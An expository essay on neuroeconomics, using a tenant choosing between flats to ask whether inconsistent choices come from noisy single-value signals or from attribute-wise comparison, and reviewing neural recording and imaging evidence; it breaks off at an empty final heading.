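# Common-currency value signals, attribute-by-attribute comparison and inconsistent choice

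## Inconsistent choice and two accounts of what the brain compares

Neuroeconomics combines the recording methods of neuroscience with economic theory to study how brains choose between options. Much of this work assumes that the brain values every kind of option on a single scale, called a common currency, and then chooses the option with the highest value. People and animals do not always choose as this assumption predicts. For example, they sometimes choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, a pattern called a preference cycle. One account holds that the brain assigns each option a single value, and that noise in computing or reading that value causes inconsistent choices. Another holds that the brain compares options attribute by attribute, or only relative to each other, which would not require a single value for each option.

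A tenant is choosing between three flats. Flat A has 60 square metres and costs €1,100 a month, flat B has 55 and costs €1,000, and flat C has 50 and costs €900. The letting agent offers them in pairs. Between A and B she takes A, because it is larger and the rents are similar, and she takes B over C for the same reason. But between A and C she notices the €200 difference in rent and takes C, so her three choices form a cycle.

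### Preference, utility and transitivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A utility function gives each option a number, with a higher number for A than for B exactly when the person prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all would describe the same preferences. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that for a finite set of options, such as three flats, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two options, ties allowed.

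The tenant's choices fail this condition. Her numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. But a claim about her brain needs further premises. The contradiction arises only if each flat has a context-free value (a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives), if these numbers stayed constant across the three choices, and if she chose the flat with the higher number every time. Those who attribute the inconsistency to noise deny that the numbers stayed constant or that she always chose the higher one. Those who favour attribute-wise or relative comparison deny that each flat had a context-free value.

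Many economists treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality. The best-known argument for it is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey. Suppose the tenant would pay a €10 fee to move from B to A, from C to B, or from A to C. The agent could move her through all three flats and collect €30 each time she returned to the one where she began. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of what she has already paid, and a tenant who remembers the previous round may refuse.

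### Four kinds of inconsistency

The mildest inconsistency is switching, in which a person meets the same pair of options twice and chooses differently. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which people did this with identical lotteries, although neither the wording nor the setting had changed. Switching alone can produce cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. There are eight ways to choose between the three pairs that three options form, and two of them are cycles, so someone who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

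Economists work with budgets more often than with pairs because shoppers choose quantities. The standard test of consistency for budgets is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A shopper who buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. If y would have cost less, she reveals a strict preference for x. Her purchases violate GARP when a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to some bundle z and she also reveals a strict preference for z over x.

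Two shopping trips can be enough to violate GARP. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* illustrates this with a shopper who has $8 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys two apples and three oranges. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and she buys three apples and two oranges. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $7 and had a dollar left for more fruit, so she has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with quantity accounts for all of them. The requirement that utility rise with quantity matters because a shopper who was indifferent between everything could buy anything without contradicting herself.

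Hardly anyone satisfies GARP over a long series of budgets. In the usual task, a subject divides tokens between two accounts at an exchange rate that changes from round to round. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, used 25 rounds. Kurtz-David and colleagues gave 108 such choices to 33 people in a scanner, with each account equally likely to pay out. None of them satisfied GARP. The median subject committed 59 violations, while simulated subjects who chose at random had a median of about 4,568. A pass-or-fail test misses this large difference between the subjects and random choosers. The number of violations can also be inflated by a single careless choice, since one choice can be part of many chains.

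In a majority cycle, a person who meets each pair many times chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in more than half of the repetitions of each pair. This pattern is harder to attribute to carelessness. It violates weak stochastic transitivity, which *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* defines as the requirement that P(A over C) exceed 0.5 whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) both do. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on an earlier study of the same name, count this as one of two established criteria for transitive preference in people whose choices vary. The other criterion assumes that each choice follows a transitive ranking, drawn anew each time from a fixed distribution. It implies the triangle inequality, under which P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over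 A) sum to at most 2.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, argue that counting cycles in a single pass through the pairs cannot distinguish a person with intransitive preferences from one whose transitive preferences vary from moment to moment. To tell the two apart, they showed each subject ten pairs, fifteen times each. Majority cycles seem to be uncommon. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found little evidence that people violate weak stochastic transitivity. The review did find many violations of a stronger rule, under which P(A over C) must be at least as large as the greater of P(A over B) and P(B over C).

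Preferences can also shift when a third option joins the set. After choosing C over A, the tenant hears of flat D, which has 58 square metres and costs €1,150. D is smaller and more expensive than A, so she has no reason to want it, but its presence makes A more attractive to her, and she takes A. Psychologists call an option like D a decoy. Her choices violate a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia lists as property alpha, which requires that whatever a person chooses from a larger set, she also chooses from any smaller set that contains it. This can happen without a cycle in her preferences, and it isn't always a mistake. A polite guest may leave an apple that is the last fruit in the bowl but take it if there is also an orange, because she would no longer be taking the last piece.

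### Combining first or comparing first

On the option-wise account, the brain combines each option's attributes into one value before comparing options. Suppose a square metre is worth €22 a month to the tenant. Flat A's 60 square metres are then worth €1,320 to her, and subtracting the rent leaves a value of 220. Flat B comes to 210 and flat C to 200. She chooses the flat with the higher value from any pair the agent offers, so she takes A over B, B over C and A over C. A different price per square metre might change this order, but it could not produce a cycle, because three unequal numbers always have a first, a second and a third. If her choices do form a cycle, the cause must be error. The three values are only 10 or 20 apart, so if her estimate of each drifts by 20 or so between viewings, she will sometimes choose C over A after choosing A over B and B over C.

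On the attribute-wise account, the brain first compares the flats on each attribute, then combines the differences. Suppose the tenant gives 1 point to an advantage of 5 square metres and 2 points to an advantage of 10. She gives no points to a rent gap of €100, because she would hardly notice it, and 3 points to a gap of €200.

| Pair | Size | Rent | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 for A | 0 | A by 1 |
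| B and C | 1 for B | 0 | B by 1 |
| A and C | 2 for A | 3 for C | C by 1 |

This cycle involves no error, and she would repeat it every time. She never gives any flat an overall score. The cycle arises because she scores rent unevenly. If a €200 difference had scored exactly twice as much as a €100 difference, comparing the flats attribute by attribute would have produced the same choices as scoring each flat as a whole, because the sum of the differences between two flats equals the difference between their sums. The order of the steps therefore affects choices only when the brain transforms the differences nonlinearly before adding them up, as Amos Tversky's model of attribute differences allows.

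Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, use flat-hunting to argue that a single value for each option is convenient but not necessary. A flat-hunter can choose the flat that is best on one attribute, or compare the flats on every attribute and choose the one that wins most often. They also mention the priority heuristic, in which people compare options on one dimension and move to the next only if the first does not decide the choice. They note that a heuristic of this general sort can produce a stable preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

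An intermediate possibility is relative coding, in which the brain signals something like a value for each flat, but the signal depends on how that flat compares with the others on offer. Flat B could then evoke a strong response beside a worse flat and a weak response beside a better one.

### From "as if" to the brain

None of this would matter much to most economists. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people behave as if they computed and compared values, just as a skilled billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry. Similarly, a consumer whose purchases satisfy GARP need not have utilities in her head. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, hold that standard economics "does not address mental processes". Consistent choice shows that a utility function would describe the behaviour, but not what produced it. The study of the nematode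 *C. elegans* illustrates the need for caution, since it reports that even this worm chooses between bacterial foods as if it were maximising utility.

Neuroeconomists went further and asked whether utility is physically represented in the brain. Stott and Redish (2015) reason in *Representations of Value in the Brain* that if decisions come from computations in nervous tissue, and consistent decisions require a common scale, one would expect to find abstract representations of value in that tissue. Kurtz-David and colleagues add a reason to look for utility in the brain that bears directly on inconsistency. Economic theorists had already proposed that utilities fluctuate at random, but while nobody could observe a utility, such theories only weakly constrained what people might choose. Recording the fluctuating quantity itself would test the idea much more stringently.

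The common-currency value that researchers were looking for is more than the economists' utility, which only has to rank the options, because it also has to quantify how much each one is worth. Hayden and Niv, who doubt that the brain uses such a value by default, define it as a single number assigned to each option in its own right, in the same units for apples, money and free time.

### Where researchers look, and with what

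Three brain regions come up often in this research. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies behind the eye sockets and is the source of most recordings of value-related neurons in monkeys. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) adjoins it towards the midline and is the human region that researchers most often report as tracking subjective value. Stott and Redish warn that some papers use the two names for the same region. The striatum lies deeper in the brain and is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei that form a loop with the cortex. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, responds to rewards and to stimuli that predict them, and receives dense input from the dopamine system.

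Studies in people usually use functional MRI, which measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by seconds. It covers the whole brain in healthy volunteers, but each point in the image pools a very large number of neurons, so it cannot show what single cells are doing. If the same patch of vmPFC responds to the value of snacks and of money, different neurons within the patch may still handle each. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* makes this point about overlapping activity, which is consistent with a common scale but does not prove one. It adds that a very good option also attracts attention, so a signal of importance can be mistaken for a signal of value.

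Electrodes in monkeys record the firing of individual neurons millisecond by millisecond, but they reach few cells, and the animals have usually trained for a long time on a handful of options. Hayden and Niv observe that some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it. They argue that with only three or four options, cells that simply encode which option is present could look like value cells by chance.

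Both methods yield correlations, whereas studies of brain damage can show whether a region is needed. The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that the interpretation of such studies depends heavily on which kind of inconsistency is measured. They conclude that damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe had made patients' valuations more variable but left them transitive. The thirteen patients produced cycles in 9.9 per cent of cases in a single pass, against 5.7 per cent for healthy subjects, which alone would suggest a loss of transitive preference. On the repeated pairs, however, none of the thirteen significantly violated the triangle inequality in any of three categories of goods. Ten patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe had nearly as many cycles, 9.1 per cent, so the effect may not be specific to the ventromedial region.

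### Several evaluators or one faulty readout

An evaluator here is a process inside an agent that can rank the options on its own. The tenant might have one evaluator with a noisy readout, or several that disagree. Stott and Redish note that value signals appear in many parts of the brain, and ask whether familiar irrationalities such as loss aversion arise when those signals conflict. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* names a mixture of motivations within one test as a possible source of intransitive triplets.

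This can happen in a group without any error. If three flatmates rank the flats A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each of them is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox of voting. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* applies a related result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, to a single person and concludes that if the considerations behind a choice provide only rankings, with no common unit between them, inconsistency in everyday choice must be possible.

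The tenant's cycle fits neither description neatly. The scoring table produces it with no noise and no vote, and it is not obvious whether her comparisons of size and rent are two evaluators or two steps of one procedure. The question is whether her choices, or recordings from her brain while she makes them, could show whether the cycle comes from a disagreement between several evaluators, a faulty readout of one value, or a procedure that never computed a value for any flat.

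## The evidence for a single value signal

Suppose the tenant could spend an extra €200 a month on a larger flat or save it for a longer summer holiday. If her brain compares the two in a common currency, the signal for their value must meet four conditions. It must respond to both flats and holidays. It must put them on the same scale, so that a flat and a holiday she likes equally produce equal activity. It must combine all the attributes that matter to her, such as size and rent. It must also be context-free, giving a flat the same value whether the alternative is a holiday or another flat. A signal can meet only some of these conditions. For example, a brain region might respond to both flats and holidays but use a different scale for each.

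Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends a looser definition. It defines a common currency as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad the options are overall, through either their values or only the differences between them. This includes models in which a person judges how much better one option is on each attribute and then adds up the judgements. The tenant's scoring table would qualify because it converts size and rent into the same points, yet it produces a cycle, so a common currency in this wide sense does not guarantee transitive choice. Without noise, choices would be transitive if each flat had a value that did not depend on context.

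One argument for a common currency, which Sripada calls the "How else?" argument, doesn't depend on brain recordings. Without a shared unit, the brain would need an exchange rate for every pair of goods. For ten goods, it would have to store 45 rates instead of ten values, and revise nine of them whenever one good became better or worse. The rates could also contradict each other. For example, someone might treat an apple as worth two pears, a pear as worth two plums, and a plum as worth an apple. This is a good reason to look for a common currency, but the brain may lack such a mechanism even if it would be useful, and Sripada accepts that the hypothesis could be false.

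Sripada also allows the common currency to operate only during learning, not during choice. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, a policy gradient method raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the rewards that follow it. A player who learned rock-paper-scissors this way would end up making each move a third of the time, without storing a value for any of them. Critics regard such methods as value-free, but Sripada replies that the rewards behind each adjustment already lie on a single scale. If so, a brain could rely on a common currency and still show no value signal at the moment of choice, which is when most experimenters look for one.

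### Different goods on one scale

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) offered monkeys pairs of juices in varying amounts while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). The monkeys' choices showed how much of one juice they would give up to get another. For example, if a monkey chooses one drop of apple juice over two drops of water, chooses four drops of water over one drop of apple juice, and splits its choices evenly when offered three drops of water, then a drop of apple juice is worth three drops of water to that monkey.

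*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three types of neuron found in the experiment. The activity of offer value cells followed the value of one particular juice. Chosen value cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey took, and taste cells showed which juice that was. These three variables explained the recordings significantly better than many others, including the difference between the two values and their sum. The cells' activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

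Chosen value cells come closest to a common currency. In the example, such a cell would respond equally to one drop of apple juice and three drops of water, although the drinks differ in taste and volume. But its activity depends on which drink the monkey takes, so it is hard to see how it could be an input to that choice. Offer value cells could be inputs, but each tracks the value of only one drink. The monkey's brain would have to compare the activity of two groups of cells, which would work only if both groups used the same units.

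Two juices are fairly similar goods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a more demanding experiment by Watson and Platt, in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) followed the value implied by this trade-off.

Studies of people have used a wider range of goods. In 2009, researchers at the California Institute of Technology scanned people making decisions about food, consumer goods and money, and found one area of the vmPFC that became more active as the value of any of the three increased. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists similar findings in the vmPFC, the OFC and the striatum for pleasant smells and tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. Levy and Glimcher's meta-analysis of earlier imaging studies, in *The root of all value* (2012), pointed to one subregion of the vmPFC as the main site of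 a common scale. In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, however, juice and money produced only partly overlapping activity in the vmPFC.

Overlap alone is weak evidence for a shared signal, so researchers have also used pattern classifiers, which are programs that learn to predict value from the pattern of activity across many points in a brain image. If a classifier trained on snacks can also predict the value of DVDs, the activity patterns for the two kinds of goods must have something in common.

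Researchers at Trinity College Dublin tried this in 2013 with thirteen people, who bid up to €4 for an 80 per cent chance of winning a snack, a sum of money or a consumer item such as a book. In an upper part of the vmPFC, classifiers trained on any one category predicted value in the other two. On the underside of the frontal lobe, the researchers found one pattern specific to food and, further forward, another specific to consumer items, but none specific to money. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (Cross, Webb and O'Doherty, 2025) treats this arrangement of category-specific values alongside an integrated one as consistent with a common currency.

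However, the classifiers only had to distinguish high values from low ones, and the researchers split each category at the person's median bid. People bid less on average for food than for consumer items, so a €2 snack could count as high and a €2 book as low. The experiment therefore supports a shared pattern for items that a person values highly compared with others in the same category. It does not show whether a snack and a book that someone values equally produce the same activity.

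A 2025 classifier test has a similar gap. In *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, which examines value signals in opioid addiction, classifiers trained on gambles with known odds could also predict the value of gambles with unknown odds. This worked in the vmPFC, the striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain. But every gamble was for money, so the test doesn't show whether the signal also carries over to other kinds of goods.

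Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, tested for a common scale more directly. They had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices for money, food and water, which can be used to calculate each person's exchange rate between rewards. If a snack is worth €3 to someone, the snack and the €3 should have the same effect on the BOLD signal on a common scale. An area in the vmPFC and another in the striatum tracked the value of both money and food, but the two values were on a common scale only in the vmPFC. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a similar result for money and attractive faces, where activity in the rear part of the vmPFC tracked the rate at which people exchanged one for the other.

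Equal activity for two goods does not necessarily mean that the brain has converted them into one unit. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the orbitofrontal cortex represents rewards as different as a taste and warmth on a common scale, but keeps them distinct rather than converting them into a common currency. A common scale would be hard to distinguish from a common currency using a scanner that averages over many neurons.

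Cross and colleagues found a case in which the value scale changes. In their preprint, fourteen people bid for foods, consumer goods and bundles of two items, then spent three days in the scanner choosing between these and a fixed sum of money, each completing more than 900 trials. Each extra dollar that someone bid for an item alone added only about 73 cents to their bid for a bundle containing it. In the vmPFC, classifiers trained on single items could predict the value of bundles, but those trained on bundles could not predict the value of single items. In several other frontal regions, prediction worked in both directions. So far this favours a common currency, since single items and bundles seem to share a pattern of activity.

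But activity in part of the vmPFC tracked an option's value relative to others of its type more closely than its value in dollars. People bid $3.34 on average for a single food item and $5.96 for a bundle of two, so a $4 item was above average for its type and a $4 bundle was below. The single item should therefore produce more activity, even though the person would pay the same for either. Single items and bundles appeared in random order, so the scale must have changed from trial to trial. Levy and Glimcher's result could still hold if the money and food in their experiment covered similar ranges of value. But a scale that changes with the type of option cannot be the absolute scale that a strict common currency requires.

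### Combining the attributes

Economists represent trade-offs between attributes with indifference curves, which join combinations that a person likes equally. If the tenant values each extra square metre at €22 a month, he or she is indifferent between 60 square metres for €1,100, 55 for €990 and 50 for €880. A signal that combines size and rent should be the same for all three flats. If the rent of one flat falls, the signal for that flat should rise, because it moves to a better curve.

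Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, applied this test to 24 people and two milkshakes, one fatty and the other sugary. Each person made 504 choices between bundles containing different amounts of the two. The researchers used these choices to work out three indifference curves for each person, with five bundles on each. In the scanner, people saw one bundle at a time, and in half of the trials they also bid up to 20 pence for it. Their bids were higher for bundles on higher curves but showed no trend along a curve, which confirms that the curves captured what the bundles were worth to them.

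Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the OFC was likewise stronger for bundles on higher curves and did not differ significantly between the five bundles on one curve. The striatum and the OFC also responded more strongly to a preferred bundle when it contained less of one milkshake than the bundle on the lower curve, so the amount of that milkshake alone cannot explain the response.

Half of this evidence is that the researchers found no differences between bundles on the same curve. The BOLD signal is noisy, so they could easily have missed small ones. Other regions, mostly in the cortex, did respond differently to bundles on the same curve, and the researchers did not examine these further. They also could not rule out that the signal reflected a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward a person now expects and the reward that earlier trials had led them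 to expect. In their simulations, this error had a correlation of about 0.93 with the value of the bundle. Since both components were milkshakes and people saw only one bundle at a time, the experiment does not test whether the signal extends to other kinds of goods or stays the same when the alternatives change.

Recordings from monkeys support the idea that single neurons combine attributes too. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, the rewards lost their appeal at different rates, and both the choices and the responses of OFC neurons shifted accordingly. A neuron that tracked only the physical amounts would have responded as before.

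*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) reports similar integration outside the cortex, in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. The continuity axiom requires that, when an animal ranks three gambles from best to worst, some probabilistic mixture of the best and the worst be exactly as attractive as the middle one. The choices of two macaques were consistent with this. When the researchers showed the monkeys cues for the probability or the size of a reward without offering a choice, amygdala neurons responded equally to cues that the monkeys valued equally. This is expected if the neurons encode value on a common scale, though here the scale only had to cover probability and size.

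The attributes that enter the value signal vary from person to person. *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system* (2009) describes dieters who chose foods in a brain scanner. In those who showed self-control, vmPFC activity reflected both how tasty and how healthy a food was. In the others, it reflected only taste. So a value signal needs to include only the attributes that influence the person's choices. When the dieters exercised self-control, activity also rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, and correlated with activity in the vmPFC. The researchers interpret this as one region adjusting the value signal in another. The correlation doesn't require a second evaluator that ranks foods by health, though the dieters might have had one.

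*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) is the most direct challenge to integration. Perkins and Rich showed monkeys a separate visual cue for each attribute of an option and tracked their gaze. OFC neurons responded to the value of the attribute the monkey was looking at, independently of the option's other attributes. When each option is a single image, a monkey may take in all its attributes at once, so a response to separate attributes can resemble a response to their combined value. Some earlier reports of integrated value in the OFC may therefore need retesting with separate cues.

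### Neurons that ignore the alternatives

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) offered monkeys the same juice paired with different alternatives. An OFC neuron's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was available, a property they call menu invariance. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to a diner whose neurons respond the same way to steak whether the alternative is salmon or lobster.

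Suppose neurons of this kind encode a value of 6 for a serving of apple juice, 4 for grape juice and 2 for water, whatever the other option is. Like the fixed values of the tenant's three flats, these numbers cannot produce a cycle. The monkey could take water over apple only if a value changed, for example if apple fell below 2 whenever the alternative was water, and menu invariance rules that out. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that this may be why the choices of people and animals are mostly transitive.

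Noise can still reverse a choice, so menu-invariant neurons may occasionally produce a cycle. But as long as the noise is equally likely to favour either option, the better option is chosen more than half the time, so a majority cycle cannot occur.

Transitive choices do not require menu invariance. If the neurons halved both values whenever water was on offer, the monkey would make the same choices. One therefore cannot tell from its choices whether its neurons are menu-invariant.

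Neither set of recordings tested the kind of choice on which the two accounts differ. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that behavioural economists can design choices in which people systematically violate transitivity, and they call for experiments on the limits of menu invariance. If a neuron's response to a juice doesn't depend on the alternatives when a monkey's choices are transitive, it might still depend on them in a choice like the tenant's, where a large gap in rent changes what she attends to. The responses of OFC neurons also depend partly on context, since they adapt to the range of values the animal has recently encountered. Even so, the 2026 paper *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* builds its model on menu invariance and the three types of OFC neuron.

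Menu invariance also depends on where and when researchers record. *Neuronal representations of value* contrasts the OFC with the parietal cortex, where neurons respond to the value of a particular location or action. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports on the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct eye movements. Just after a monkey looked at an item, the neurons' response depended on the menu. Later in the same fixation, activity related to the item's value no longer varied with the menu when the researchers analyzed trials separately by what the monkey chose.

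### How a network could build a value

*Under construction* compares choosing between options to picking a cake at a baker's counter, and notes that the common-currency account doesn't explain how the brain converts a cake into a value. Most models of choice take values as given and explain how the brain selects the highest. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, consider selection the easy part, and propose an artificial neural network that outputs value.

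Their network has two layers. Units in the first layer respond to an option's features, such as a flat's size and rent. Units in the second layer combine these features, and a neuron outside the network computes the option's value as a weighted sum of the second-layer units' activity. Some weights are positive and others negative, so some units become more active as value rises and others less active.

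This could explain why scanners find a positive relation between value and OFC activity while individual neurons vary in both directions. Suppose the tenant's flats A, B and C again have values of 220, 210 and 200. One second-layer unit's activity is 500 plus the value, and another's is 500 minus the value. Their activities are 720 and 280 for flat A, and 700 and 300 for flat C. Half the difference between the two units gives the value exactly, but their total is 1,000 for every flat, so a scanner that measured only the total would detect no difference between the flats. With two rising units and one falling unit, the total would be 1,720 for flat A and 1,700 for flat C, a difference of about 1 per cent.

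Pessiglione and Daunizeau looked for simulated networks in which total activity correlated with value as weakly as it does in human data, where the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. In these networks, between 49.8 and 65.6 per cent of units became more active as value rose, compared with 53.8 per cent of neurons in an earlier set of recordings from the OFC of monkeys. The two kinds of data are therefore compatible, but this is weak support for the model, because neurons unrelated to value would also divide roughly evenly between positive and negative correlations.

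They also give a conceptual reason for treating value as an output. Neurons in the visual system can represent an object's speed because the object has a speed, but the value of a banana is not a property of the outside world. A region that merely represented value would have to receive it from another region that had already worked it out. They add that people can rate how much they like a single item, which requires more than ranking it against an alternative on offer. This argument is weaker, because someone could rate a banana by ranking it among other foods they remember.

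To model choices between two options, Pessiglione and Daunizeau added feedback connections that let the network represent the values of both the current option and the previous one. Simulated damage to this version produced systematically intransitive preferences. A network designed to calculate a single value can therefore produce repeated preference cycles without a second evaluator. Pessiglione and Daunizeau think this result matches the behavior of patients with OFC damage, but the patients in Yu and colleagues' experiment had variable preferences that were still transitive.

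## How noise in a single value produces inconsistent choices

A brain that gives each option one context-free value can still make inconsistent choices if that value varies from moment to moment. The usual way to model this is a random utility model. In the version Kurtz-David and colleagues use, each option has a fixed value v, every choice adds a random error e to it, and the person takes the option with the highest total, v + e. Ryan Webb, one of the researchers, explains that someone who values Coke above Pepsi should choose Coke every time, but because neural activity fluctuates, "every so often, the Pepsi is better than the Coke".

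*Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) traces the model to work by Block and Marschak in 1960, before neuroeconomics existed. Economists usually interpret the error as factors the researcher cannot observe, such as how thirsty the shopper was, rather than as randomness in the choice itself. Kurtz-David and colleagues treat it as an actual fluctuation in a neural signal.

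### Three options with noisy values

Suppose options A, B and C have average values of 7, 4 and 2, and the brain draws a new value for each option every time it chooses between two of them. The draws follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The draws are never negative and are occasionally very large. Kurtz-David and colleagues use a distribution of this kind because neural activity is skewed in the same way. They set the standard deviation of the logarithm to 0.7, so a draw one standard deviation above the median is about twice the median.

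The chance that A beats B depends only on the ratio of their averages:

P(A over B) = Φ( ln(7/4) / (0.7 × √2) ) = Φ(0.565) ≈ 0.71

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and √2 appears because both draws vary. By the same formula, B beats C about 76 per cent of the time and A beats C about 90 per cent.

Choices can form a cycle in two ways. One is A over B, B over C and C over A, with a probability of 0.714 × 0.758 × 0.103, or about 5.6 per cent. The other is the reverse, with a probability of 0.286 × 0.242 × 0.897, or about 6.2 per cent. About 12 per cent of single passes through the three pairs form a cycle, roughly half the rate from tossing a coin for each pair. A cycle can occur only if there are new draws for each choice, not if one set of three draws settles all three choices.

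Repeating each choice many times distinguishes these accidental cycles from a majority cycle. If each pair were presented 100 times, this person would choose A over B about 71 times, B over C about 76 times and A over C about 90 times, so the majority choices would follow the ranking A, B, C. Even with only fifteen repetitions of each pair, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, chance would produce a majority cycle in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

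### When the majority follows the values

Weak stochastic transitivity holds under many kinds of noise. A beats C whenever the difference between their errors, e(C) − e(A), is smaller than the difference between their values, v(A) − v(C). If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, their difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The option with the higher value then wins more than half the time, which is enough for weak stochastic transitivity. The logarithms of the log-normal draws meet this condition, because each is a fixed number plus an error with the same spread.

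When a person ranks three options A, B, C, noise of the same shape also implies the stronger rule that P(A over C) must be at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). The gap in value between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and errors are less likely to reverse a larger gap. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) writes the rule as a set of linear inequalities that researchers can test against observed choice rates. The three choice rates could come in six orders, and the stronger rule allows only the two in which A over C is highest.

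Rieskamp and colleagues found many violations of strong stochastic transitivity but little evidence against the weak form. Noise with the same spread for every option can't explain this pattern, but noise that varies between options can. Suppose a tenant values flats A, B and C at 220, 210 and 200. She has visited A and B but has seen only photographs of C, so her estimates of A and B have a standard deviation of 10 and her estimate of C has one of 30. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, she chooses A over B 76 per cent of the time, B over C 62 per cent and A over C 74 per cent. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 76 per cent, the higher of the first two, while weak transitivity requires only that it be at least 50. Attribute-wise comparison might also explain both findings.

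### Three dice that beat each other

Noise of different shapes can break even weak stochastic transitivity. Take three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces apiece:

- Die A has 2, 4 and 9.
- Die B has 1, 6 and 8.
- Die C has 3, 5 and 7.

Suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number equally likely. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs, because its 9 beats all three numbers on B and its 2 and 4 each beat the 1. B also beats C in five of nine, because its 8 beats all three numbers on C and its 6 beats the 3 and the 5. C beats A just as often, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat both the 2 and the 4. An agent whose values for three options fluctuated like these dice would have a majority cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not. This would happen even though the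 agent gave each option one value at a time, from a distribution that did not depend on the alternatives, and always chose the option with the higher value.

The cycle can persist even when the dice have different averages. The three dice all have an average of 5, but adding half a point to every number on C raises its average to 5.5 without reversing any of the comparisons. B, with an average of 5, still beats C five times out of nine, so the options' average values don't determine which one wins more often.

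Unequal amounts of noise are not enough to produce the cycle. The tenant's estimate of flat C varied three times as much as the others without producing one, because when errors are independent and symmetrical around zero, the option with the higher value always wins more often. Log-normal values with different spreads cannot produce a majority cycle either, because the option with the higher median wins more often and medians can always be ranked. The dice differ in how skewed their values are, with A usually low and occasionally very high, and B usually fairly high and occasionally very low.

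*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) proves a related result about lotteries. In its model, an agent that learns from rewards prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X for some lotteries X, Y and Z. The proof starts with lotteries that have the same average payoff but different distributions, then slightly raises the average of one. As with the dice, the cycle comes from the shapes of the distributions.

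A cycle as weak as the one between the dice would be hard to detect. A single pass through the three pairs gives a cycle 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for coin tosses. An experimenter would need about 320 repetitions of each pair for a true rate of five in nine to be two standard errors above one half. Animals and people may not have noise of this kind, but the example shows that a majority cycle does not prove that the options lack single values.

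### The triangle inequality

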